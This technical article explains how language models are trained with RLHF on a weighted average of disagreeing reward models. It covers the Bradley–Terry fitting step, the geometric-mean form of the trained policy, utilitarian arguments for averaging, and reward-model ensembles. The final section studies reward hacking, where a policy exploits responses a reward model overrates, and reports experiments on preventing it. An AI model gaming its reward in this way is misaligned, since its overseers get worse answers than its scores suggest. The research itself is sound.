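# Training a language model on a weighted average of disagreeing reward models

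## Reward models that disagree and the policy trained on them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, developers fit a scoring function called a reward model to the comparisons, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce answers with higher scores. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats RLHF as one stage of today's longer training process, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. The RLHF stage handles style and judgment, where answers can't be checked against a known solution.

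People judge answers differently, so a developer may fit several reward models, say one for each group of people, and train a single language model on a weighted average of their scores. The average takes little compute and works with standard training methods. Its effect on the disagreement is less obvious, and is easier to understand after seeing how training works with a single reward.

### From comparisons to scores

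The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips, each a second or two long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. The researchers chose comparisons because people found them easier to give than numerical scores in some domains, and they were just as useful for learning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to language models. Numerical scores were again difficult to give, so labelers picked the best of four texts instead.

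A comparison shows which response someone liked better, and nothing about how much better. The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of someone preferring y to y′ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

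If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if the first response's reward is one point higher, and to 88% if it is two points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the chance that one beats the other. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary.

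The reward model itself is normally a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Developers fit it by minimizing, on average over the data,

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)).

A pair contributes a loss of 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response one point below. Training adjusts the scores to reduce this loss.

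Now suppose 60% of people choose y and 40% choose y′. The score gap that fits this best is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Two very different populations produce this same gap. In one, six people in ten strongly prefer y and the other four strongly prefer y′. In the other, everybody is nearly indifferent and picks y six times out of ten. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes the effect as disagreement being absorbed into a smaller margin between the responses, without being explicitly recorded as uncertainty.

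### From scores to a policy

The language model in training is called the policy, written π, because for each prompt it defines a probability distribution over responses. The reference policy, π_ref, is the same model before this stage. The standard objective is

max over π of E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for drift. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they separate. The coefficient β sets the price, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. (Some authors, among them Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, put the inverse of β in front of the penalty, and the letter then runs the other way.)

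Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps some randomness in the policy. It also stops the policy from producing texts unlike any that the labelers saw, where the reward model's scores mean little. In their style tasks, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic, since labelers judged only the style.

For a fixed reward the objective has an exact solution, which Halpern and colleagues also give:

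π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

If one response outscores another by 0.2 and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e², about 7.4. Halving β raises the factor to about 55, so a small gap in reward can produce a large difference in behavior. Actual training runs may stop before the odds shift this far. Meta, for example, trained Llama 2 with β values of 0.01 or 0.005 but for only 200 to 400 iterations, using held-out prompts to decide when to stop. Still, the formula shows which way training pushes the policy, and r enters it only as a single number.

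### Why one reward model was the default

Developers average the scores partly because the optimizer needs one number per response. Reinforcement learning developed around problems with a single well-defined reward, such as the score in a game, and RLHF uses the same format. Lambert writes that a preference model at best compresses "a multi-dimensional reward landscape" into one scalar.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF methods treat everyone's choices as coming from one true reward function, plus noise. On that view annotators are interchangeable, and it makes sense to train a single reward model on all their comparisons.

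The early data did not obviously contradict this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports that its roughly 40 contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time and calls that quite high. That rate could reflect noise around a consensus, with about 84% of labelers favoring the same response on every pair. It could also reflect a divided population, with just under half of the pairs unanimous and the rest split evenly. The InstructGPT data could do little to distinguish these cases because most comparisons went to only one contractor, for reasons of cost.

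In a section of their paper headed "Who are we aligning to?", the researchers acknowledge that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. They suggest models that users could condition on the preferences of particular groups, and add that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target when a text mostly affects a minority.

Disagreement is easier to see in datasets with several labels per comparison. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two of them, leaving out pairs on which people had only slight preferences or none. Annotators still disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, where three to five did. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that repeated ratings from the same two sources often fall into clusters or opposite camps instead of varying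 slightly around a mean.

Zhang and colleagues then trained ordinary reward models on this data. Developers commonly reduce split votes to the majority's choice before training, so a model trained on those labels cannot learn that a vote was close. But the reward models gave divisive and agreed pairs similar margins even when the researchers trained them on every individual label. A perfect fit would produce the smaller margin in the 60–40 calculation above, but a real reward model has to generalize across thousands of prompts and may not shrink the margin even that much.

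### Where several heads come from

The alternative is to keep several scoring functions, or reward heads, r_1, r_2 and so on, which can be separate models or separate outputs of a shared model. Developers obtain them in quite different ways.

Some datasets, such as PRISM, record which groups their annotators belong to. PRISM covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites it as evidence against the single-reward assumption. A developer can use such records to fit one head per country, age band or political leaning. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) takes a similar approach within one network, whose components specialize in the ratings of particular demographic groups. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) fine-tunes a separate language model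 on each subgroup's feedback. One motive for such work is that pooled models serve some people badly. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) found that the opinions implicit in existing reward models matched those of several demographic groups poorly.

Often nobody recorded who the annotators were, or the recorded categories don't match the real divisions among them. An algorithm can then look for groups in their choices, for instance by alternating between assigning annotators to clusters and refitting each cluster's reward. A related design splits the reward model into several expert sub-networks. *PrefMoE* (2026) tested one on simulated control tasks, raising the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while holding the total number of comparisons fixed. With 10 annotators, it did about as well as PrefMMT, a model with a single encoder. With 100, PrefMMT performed far worse than it had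 with 10, while the multi-expert model's performance barely changed. These were robotics benchmarks, so the result is weak evidence of how large the gain would be for language models.

Heads can also represent different criteria. *Llama 2* (2023) describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which Meta used because the two aims sometimes conflict and it was hard for a single model to do well on both. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model picked the preferred response 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety comparisons, the safety model did so 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. Meta used the safety score when a prompt carried a risk tag or when that score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise, rather than averaging the two. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) also starts from separate helpfulness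 and safety models. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) divides the criteria more finely. It builds rewards from rubrics, varies the weights on chosen dimensions, including political values, and uses the resulting scores to select responses for fine-tuning.

The last way to get several reward models is to repeat the fitting. Christiano and colleagues fitted several reward predictors to random resamples of the same comparisons, put them on a common scale and averaged them. These predictors differ because of chance in sampling and training, not because they represent particular people.

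### What the disagreement can mean

Two heads may score a response differently because at least one of them is mistaken, because they stand for people who want different things, or because they measure different qualities. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, gather all of these under the name "hidden context": anything that influences a judgment but never reaches the reward model as input. In their main example, a company asks students whether they want its college-admissions chatbot to mention the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most of the customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, and poorer students lose information they need to afford college. Hidden context can equally be the instruction a rater received, as when a developer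 merges comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness, or plain noise in a rater's judgment. (The same authors proved that pooled training resolves all of it by a hidden voting rule.)

Outright error seems to account for the smaller part of the disagreement, at least among human annotators. In samples of response pairs that divided annotators, Zhang and colleagues found that errors in the responses contributed to 14% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, while differing tastes in length contributed to 38% and 44%. (A case can have several causes.) In other cases, annotators disagreed over whether a refusal was right, or read a vague prompt in two reasonable ways. The remaining disagreements aren't necessarily all clashes of values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels reflect a weak preference formed on the spot, or none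 at all, and that developers should ask which kind of label they have before deciding how to combine them. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't.

Reward heads can disagree because people's preferences differ or because of estimation error, and the heads' labels don't establish which. Heads for two age groups may differ only because one group supplied very few comparisons. Heads from separate training runs on pooled data may disagree most on the prompts where the annotators were split.

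Whatever their origin, the simplest way to use K heads is to blend them. The developer picks weights w_1, …, w_K that sum to 1 and puts

R(x, y) = Σ w_k r_k(x, y)

in place of r in the training objective. Nothing else has to change. The heads may record the disagreement in great detail, but the policy learns from R alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) observes a similar break in work that models uncertainty about rewards: once the reward model is finished, policy training typically treats its predictions as the truth. What becomes of the disagreement, then, once one policy maximizes one number? And would some other way of combining the heads keep more of it?

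### A small example

Two groups and three responses are enough to make the question concrete.

| Response | Reward from group 1 (weight 0.6) | Reward from group 2 (weight 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Suppose a user asks whether the law should permit assisted dying. Response A argues that it should, B argues that it should not, and C sets out the main considerations on each side without choosing. Each group gives full marks to the answer it agrees with and none to the opposing one. Both find C tolerable and give it slightly less than half marks, perhaps because they wanted an answer that took a position. The weights could be the groups' shares of the population or a developer's decision. We also assume in the table that a point means the same to both groups, which comparisons within each group cannot establish.

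The same numbers could come from other kinds of head. If the first column held helpfulness scores and the second held safety scores, the prompt might be a risky request, with A a complete answer, B a flat refusal and C a cautious partial answer. If the columns held scores from two training runs of one reward model, at least one run would be badly wrong about A, and the runs would agree only on C.

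## What a weighted average keeps and what it discards

Every step in the argument that a blended policy learns only from R is simple. It is harder to say how much the discarded information matters, partly because some people think the average is exactly what a developer should want.

### One mean reward

The first step is a property of averages:

E_π[Σ w_k r_k(x, y)] = Σ w_k E_π[r_k(x, y)].

A developer can average over groups first or over responses first and get the same number. Either way, training maximizes the expected value of a single function, the mean reward R. In the assisted-dying example, R is 0.6 for response A, 0.4 for B and 0.45 for C.

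Many different sets of heads produce those three numbers. If the two groups had agreed completely, each giving A 0.6, B 0.4 and C 0.45, the blend and the training problem would be the same. The basic policy-gradient update multiplies the change that would make each sampled response more likely by that response's reward, so the same samples lead to the same updates. Someone who saw only the finished policy could not tell whether the groups had agreed or sharply disagreed.

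Smaller changes in preference can also cancel out. If group 1 came to like B by 0.2 more and group 2 by 0.3 less, the weighted changes would be +0.12 and −0.12, and the policy would not change. With K heads and n candidate responses, the developer starts with K × n scores, and averaging leaves n to train on. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) warns that methods can model diverse preferences in some detail and still oversimplify them by relying on one scalar reward. *Hidden Consensus* likewise warns that diversity-aware training can end up non-plural if it reduces several acceptable answers to one selected target.

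If the developer instead draws one head at random for each response, with the weights as probabilities, the expected update stays the same, because the average reward over the random draws is the weighted average. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) warn that applying the usual training updates to many possible reward functions at once tends to produce a policy that behaves in a middling way and specializes in none of them.

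The weighted average keeps some information about how strongly each group prefers a response. If group 2's reward for B were 1.6 instead of 1, the blend would rank B above A, even though group 2 has the smaller weight. Disagreement between the groups also shrinks the gap between A and B, from a full point for group 1 alone to 0.2 in the blend. But a population that unanimously and mildly preferred A would produce the same 0.2 gap.

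### Without a penalty, one answer is enough

Without the KL penalty, the policy's expected reward is an average of R over responses, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. So a policy that always gives the top-scoring response does at least as well as any other. In the example, always giving A yields a mean reward of 0.6, and giving B in 40% of replies lowers it to 0.52. If two responses tie for the top score, every mix of them has the same expected reward, so the objective allows variety but never rewards it.

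*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes this reward-maximizing policy as having no diversity in its generations. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward a single outcome to the expected-return objective itself, not to a poor optimizer. A KL penalty opposes this pressure but doesn't remove it. Adding more heads doesn't help, because R has a maximum however many heads went into it.

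### With the penalty, a geometric mean

With the penalty back in place, the optimum spreads its probability over several responses. For a fixed prompt, the developer maximizes

Σ_y π(y) R(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), subject to Σ_y π(y) = 1.

Adding a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

R(y) − β [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1] + λ = 0.

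Solving for π(y) gives the usual exponential solution, with R in place of r. Physicists call this form a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. The optimum is unique because the objective is strictly concave when β is positive, as *EXACT* (2026) notes in its proof. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language model researchers largely rediscovered results already known in control theory and reinforcement learning.

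Written out in terms of the heads, the solution is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(Σ w_k r_k(y) / β).

The weights sum to 1, so the reference probability splits into factors π_ref(y)^(w_k), one for each head. Regrouping gives

π*(y) ∝ Π_k [π_ref(y) · exp(r_k(y) / β)]^(w_k) ∝ Π_k π_k(y)^(w_k),

where π_k is the policy that head k would produce alone, with the same reference and the same β. The blended policy is therefore the weighted geometric mean of the single-head policies, rescaled to sum to 1.

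To sample from a mixture of those policies, the system instead picks a group at random according to the weights and answers as that group's policy would, so its probabilities are the ordinary average Σ w_k π_k(y). With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the example gives the following results.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward, group 1 | Average reward, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
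| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Group 1's head alone | 99.6% | 0.005% | 0.4% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Group 2's head alone | 0.005% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Blend of the heads | 74% | 10% | 16% | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 60/40 mixture of the two policies | 60% | 40% | 0.4% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The surprising column is C, which each group's own policy gives in 0.4% of replies and the blend gives in 16%. This happens because a geometric mean is pulled down sharply by a low probability. Group 2's policy almost never gives A, so A's product is only 0.996^0.6 × 0.000045^0.4, or about 0.018. The product for B is about 0.0025. For C it is 0.0041, since neither group's policy makes C as rare as Group 2's makes A. Dividing each product by their total gives 74% for A, 10% for B and 16% for C.

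An identity in *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) helps explain the difference. It implies that the geometric mean minimizes Σ w_k KL(π‖π_k), which becomes large when π often gives a response that some group's policy almost never gives. The mixture minimizes the reverse sum, Σ w_k KL(π_k‖π), which becomes large when π leaves out a response that some group's policy often gives. So the geometric mean favors answers that no group's policy rules out, while the mixture includes whatever any group's policy favors.

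The mixture is not necessarily better than the blend. Its mean reward is lower (0.52 against 0.56), though it gives group 2 more than twice as much reward. Both policies give group 2 less reward than the untrained reference does. If the two columns held helpfulness and safety scores, the mixture would fully answer a risky request 60% of the time and refuse it 40% of the time, which few developers would want. The blend wouldn't be a safe choice either, because it would fully answer the request 74% of the time.

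The blend and the mixture also respond differently to β. At β = 0.02, the blend gives A in 99.9% of replies, because even a lead of 0.15 over C is large relative to β. The mixture stays at 60% A and 40% B.

### Opposed heads cancel

If the groups have equal weights and r_2 = −r_1, the blend is zero for every response, and the optimal policy is the reference policy. This is true however strong the groups' preferences are and whatever the value of β. One group's policy multiplies the odds of each response by some factor and the other's divides them by the same factor, so the two cancel in the geometric mean.

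The heads in the example are opposed in this way on A and B, apart from a constant. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, and the reference policy gives A 90% of the time. Training on Group 1's head alone would raise A to nearly 100%, and training on Group 2's head alone would raise B to nearly 100%. An equal mixture of those two policies would give each answer about half the time. Training on the averaged reward leaves the policy at 90% A and 10% B, so the result for two equally large groups depends on whatever text the reference model learned from.

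This result is idealized, since real heads are rarely exact opposites. If they oppose each other only in part, some of their preferences survive the averaging. With equal weights and C available again, the blend in the original example gives 38% A, 38% B and 23% C, and the two groups' strong views on A and B have no effect on the odds of A against B.

### How closely real training follows the formula

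The algebra assumes that training reaches the optimum, which it may not. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) checked how well the product formula describes policies from actual training. They fine-tuned small language models, mostly with 0.6 billion parameters, on one reward at a time. They then trained other policies on weighted combinations of the rewards and compared these with products of the single-reward policies.

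On math problems with one reward for correctness and one for length, the product came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. The best single-reward policy was off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens. The researchers also combined the helpfulness and harmlessness heads of a public reward model, with harmful requests making up about half of the training prompts. On all three combinations they tried, the product was closer to the trained policy than the reference was.

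The match was worse for policies trained offline on fixed pairs of responses. The product could reach a similar reward, but it was closer to the trained policy than the reference was in only 13 of 32 cases. For some of the other policies, the researchers had to strengthen the product, because the effects of weakly related rewards partly cancelled while the training recipe ignored the rewards' overall scale. The product also combines probabilities token by token, which only approximates the formula for whole responses. Still, the results are decent evidence that the formula roughly describes the policy that training produces, at least for models of this size.

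*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that conflicting rewards interfere when they compete within one update. Its method trains a separate sub-policy for each reward and adds up the sub-policies' logits, the scores from which a language model computes its next-token probabilities. Adding weighted logits multiplies powers of the probabilities, so the combined policy is a geometric mean of the sub-policies. For the same weights, and at the exact optimum, mixing policies this way would give the same policy as blending the rewards, despite the contrast in the title.

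Unlike a blend, the method has a shared negative policy that penalizes responses for failing on any single reward. On science questions, the method beat the strongest competing method by 17.8, 8.0 and 0.6 points with three different base models. The researchers may well be right that separate training finds better policies. But a mix of policies may not preserve a 60/40 split, depending on whether the system averages logits or probabilities.

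### Better heads, same average

A developer might accept all this and still fit separate heads, because they can give a better estimate of the mean. Suppose group 1, with 60% of the raters, prefers A to B by two points, and group 2, with the other 40%, prefers B to A by four. The weighted mean favors B by 0.4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 88% of group 1 and 2% of group 2 choose A, or 54% overall. A pooled reward model fitted to those choices ranks A first, because a single choice barely reflects that group 2's preference is twice as strong.

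Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that anonymous comparisons cannot in general reveal which response has the highest average reward. Training on pooled comparisons instead implicitly follows a voting rule called the Borda count. One remedy they suggest is to learn a reward model for each type of user, average the models and relabel the data with the result.

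They also tested how much it helps to have information about users, using Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%. This is a modest improvement, and preferences about length are among the simplest kinds of preference.

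*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the mean without separate heads, using the time people take to choose. In the paper's model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, so a strong preference tends to produce a fast choice. Weighting each choice by a function of its response time recovers the population's average preference, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. The method worked on simulated data and on an existing dataset of choices between earlier and later payoffs. Datasets for training language models don't yet record response times.

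Older work on classification suggests that modelling individual annotators may not always improve predictions of the aggregate label. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) cites studies in which models with a separate output for each annotator predicted the combined label about as well as single-output models. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024) found that a baseline with no information about annotators was sometimes the best predictor of the majority label, although it predicted individuals' labels less accurately. These findings are only loosely relevant here because a majority label isn't a mean reward.

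Estimating the mean is a different goal from preserving disagreement. Someone estimating the mean treats disagreement as a source of bias to correct. A better estimate can change the policy, and would reverse the ranking in the two-against-four example, but the policy still receives one number per response.

A simulation by Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, shows how easy it is to confuse these goals. The researchers created 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20. One group liked concise answers, another detailed ones, and the third technical and formal ones. The raters made 971 comparisons in total on 20 prompts. As a baseline, the researchers fitted one reward model to all the comparisons. For the alternative, they sorted the comparisons into three clusters and fitted a simple reward model to each.

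Separate models raised overall accuracy at predicting the raters' choices from 46.9% to 67.9%. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The two groups that had done worst under the single model gained 27.6 and 32.8 points, and the third group gained 7.3.

The researchers attribute the baseline's failure to a majority dominating two minorities, which is odd because all three groups had 20 raters. The baseline also did slightly worse than chance at choosing between two responses, so part of the improvement may reflect how badly a very simple model handled conflicting data. More importantly, the researchers scored responses with the reward model that matched each preference cluster and never trained a policy. The simulation therefore shows that separate reward models can preserve differences between groups, but a developer who averaged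 the three models and trained one policy on the result would again be using a single reward R.

### Weights that change

Some of the disagreement may survive because the developer can change the weights later. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the geometric-mean formula to combine separately trained models while generating text, so users could choose new weights without retraining. With three equally weighted objectives, their method achieved 12.8% more reward than averaging the models' parameters. It did worse than training on the blend when balancing harmlessness against humor, but training on the blend requires a new run for every set of weights.

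In such a system, the separate policies preserve the disagreement, and the user or developer chooses how to weight them. Someone in group 2 can set the weights to (0, 1) and get B almost every time. But once the weights are fixed, the output is again the geometric mean for those weights, so everyone who keeps the default weights gets the same blend.

Weights can also vary by prompt, so that safety counts for more on a risky request, for example. If w_k depends on the prompt x but not on the response y, each prompt still has one mean reward, and the linearity argument applies to each prompt separately. The argument doesn't cover Meta's rule for Llama 2, which switched to the safety score whenever that score was low enough. The safety score depends on the response, so the weights weren't fixed for each prompt.

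The effect of random weights can depend on whether they are drawn in deployment or during training. If a deployed system uses weights (1, 0) in 60% of conversations and (0, 1) in the other 40%, its replies follow the 60/40 mixture. If the developer instead draws the same random weights during training, and the policy receives no input showing which weights apply, training leads to the blend.

### Whose variety the penalty preserves

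In the example, the model trained on the blend still gives B in 10% of replies and C in 16%. This spread comes from the reference policy, the gaps in R and the size of β. It would be exactly the same if both groups had agreed on the mean rewards, so it doesn't show that they disagreed.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes KL-penalized training as preserving the base policy while tilting it exponentially by the reward. If the base policy never gives B, no finite reward for B will make the trained policy give it. If the base policy gives A nine times as often as B and the two have equal mean rewards, the trained policy will too.

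GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, emphasize that changing β cannot fix this. Lowering β doesn't help a rare response catch up with a common one that has the same reward. When rewards differ, lowering β favors the highest-reward response more, and at a value such as 0.001 effectively one solution remains. Raising β moves the policy back toward the reference. Neither change makes the variety in the policy's responses reflect the variety in people's views, unless the reference policy already happened to match those views.

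A developer could try to build such a reference policy, for example by training a model to imitate answers from a representative set of writers. The penalty would then be useful because it would help preserve the range of views in those answers. But that range would come from the imitation stage, and training on the blend would still pull the policy toward the responses with the highest mean reward.

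### The utilitarian defense

A utilitarian may reply that the average discards nothing worth keeping. On this view, adding up everyone's welfare is the right way to settle a disagreement, and once R is computed correctly, there is no reason to preserve the reward heads' separate scores.

The best-known argument for the position is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns a group of individuals and a planner who evaluates outcomes on their behalf, and has four premises:

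- Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory.
- So do the planner's.
- Everybody assigns the same probabilities to events.
- If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner is indifferent too. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

The planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. By Pareto indifference, the planner's evaluation of a lottery can depend only on the list of the individuals' expected utilities. Expected utilities are linear, so a fifty-fifty gamble between two lotteries has the average of their values, both for each individual and for the planner. The planner's evaluation must therefore be a linear function of the list, which is a weighted sum plus a constant. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives a self-contained proof and derives equal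 weights by adding another indifference condition. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the planner's utility stays close to a weighted sum when Pareto unanimity nearly holds.

A policy is a lottery over responses, so the theorem applies almost directly. If group k's expected reward is its expected utility, any planner who satisfies the premises ranks policies by the blend, Σ w_k E_π[r_k]. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a related result for reinforcement learning and uses it to identify goals that no single scalar reward can express. One such goal is strict priority, where the second reward matters only for choosing among policies that are best on the first.

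Shirali and colleagues offer another argument for the average. Comparisons leave the zero point of each group's rewards arbitrary, so a developer could add 0.5 to all of group 2's rewards in the example. The blend would still rank the three responses in the same order, but a rule that scores each response by the lower of the two groups' rewards and picks the highest score would switch from C to A. Under mild assumptions, they prove that only weighted sums, plus a constant, avoid this problem. Their result is a serious difficulty for other rules if the developer has only comparisons, but less serious if something else, such as absolute ratings, fixes the zero point. The researchers themselves call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question, in which a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

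Harsanyi's premises can also be challenged. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the theorem fails when individuals use their own subjective probabilities, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also lists shared beliefs among the theorem's requirements. People who disagree about assisted dying often disagree about facts too, such as how likely a law is to lead to pressure on vulnerable patients. The basic theorem also doesn't determine what the weights should be. Doubling one group's utility scale and halving its weight leaves the planner's ranking unchanged, so "the average" means little until someone decides how to compare the groups' scales.

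The standard reply, which the economist Peter Diamond made in 1967, disputes the assumption that the planner should follow expected-utility theory. If the groups have equal weights, then always choosing A, always choosing B, and choosing each half the time all have a mean reward of 0.5. A planner who follows the theory must therefore be indifferent among these policies. Many people would say that the even split is fairer because it doesn't give everything to one side. If they are right, the planner should not obey the axiom that forces the indifference.

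A utilitarian can answer that if people value a fair split, their utilities should include that value. That may work in theory, but a reward head that scores one response at a time can't include it, because the fairness of a split is a property of the whole policy. The utilitarian can also object that the split lowers the mean reward. With the original weights, always giving A has a mean reward of 0.6, while giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time has 0.52. The split raises group 2's average reward from 0 to 0.4 and lowers group 1's from 1 to 0.6. Someone who prefers the split has to think this change is worth a loss of 0.08 in the mean, and Harsanyi's premises rule out that preference.

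## Disagreement as error: ensembles of reward models

The argument over Harsanyi's theorem concerns groups that want different things. Developers also fit several reward models to estimate a single true reward, because they don't trust any one model to get it right. Such a set is called an ensemble, and *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the main way to measure a reward model's uncertainty.

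Ensembles of reward models address overoptimization, which researchers often call reward hacking. As training goes on, the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising, but beyond some point the true quality of its responses falls, because the policy has moved toward responses that the reward model overrates.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning K scores into one:

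- the mean, m = (1/K) Σ r_k(x, y)
- the minimum, min_k r_k(x, y)
- the mean minus a variance penalty, m − λ · (1/K) Σ (r_k(x, y) − m)²

The mean is a blend with equal weights. The minimum takes the lowest score for each response separately, so different heads can determine the scores of different responses. In the last rule, λ controls how much disagreement between heads lowers a response's score.

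Suppose five heads score two answers to a question. All five give the good answer 0.7. Four give the bad answer 0.2, but the fifth, by an accident of training, gives it 3. The bad answer then has the higher mean, 0.76, so a policy trained on the mean learns to produce it. Averaging divides the fifth head's error by five, but a policy that tries many thousands of responses can find one where the error is still large enough to matter. The bad answer scores 0.2 under the minimum and 0.13 under the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, so the good answer scores higher under either rule.

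The minimum works as long as at least one head doesn't overrate the response, but a single head that underrates a good response is enough to give it a low score. The variance penalty is gentler if λ is small, but it lowers a response's score whether one head overrates the response or underrates it.

Both rules also need the heads' scores to be comparable, but training on pairwise comparisons leaves each head's zero point arbitrary. If one head's scores for a prompt are all five points below the others', the minimum is usually that head's score, and the other four have no influence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small term to the loss that pushes the sum of the two rewards in each training pair toward zero.

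### The founding experiment

Having people judge every response that a policy produces during optimization would be expensive. Coste and colleagues therefore used a setup from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for the truth. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters. They used it to judge pairs of responses, then trained much smaller reward models, with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on its verdicts. In some runs they also flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators often disagree about that much. Each ensemble normally had five reward models trained on identical data. These differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples.

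The researchers then optimized against these heads in two ways. Best-of-n sampling requires no further training and returns the highest-scoring of n responses, with n as high as 12,500 here. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, changes the policy in small steps.

With best-of-n and 44-million-parameter heads, the ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single head by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still overoptimized, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not. But the three rules performed similarly against responses chosen by a single head. The mean won 57.8% of comparisons, the minimum 58.3% and the variance penalty 58.2%.

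The differences were larger with PPO. With the smallest heads and noisy labels, policies trained on the mean beat those trained on a single head only 50.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance penalty. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single head needed β = 0.2, which considerably limited how much the policy improved.

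Coste and colleagues also measured how much the heads disagreed about the policy's responses. With noisy labels, the variance grew by about 2.5 times during training on the mean and by about 20% with the variance penalty. This fits the explanation that training on the mean favors responses that some heads overrate. Four heads did about as well as five and noticeably better than three, and most reasonable values of λ worked.

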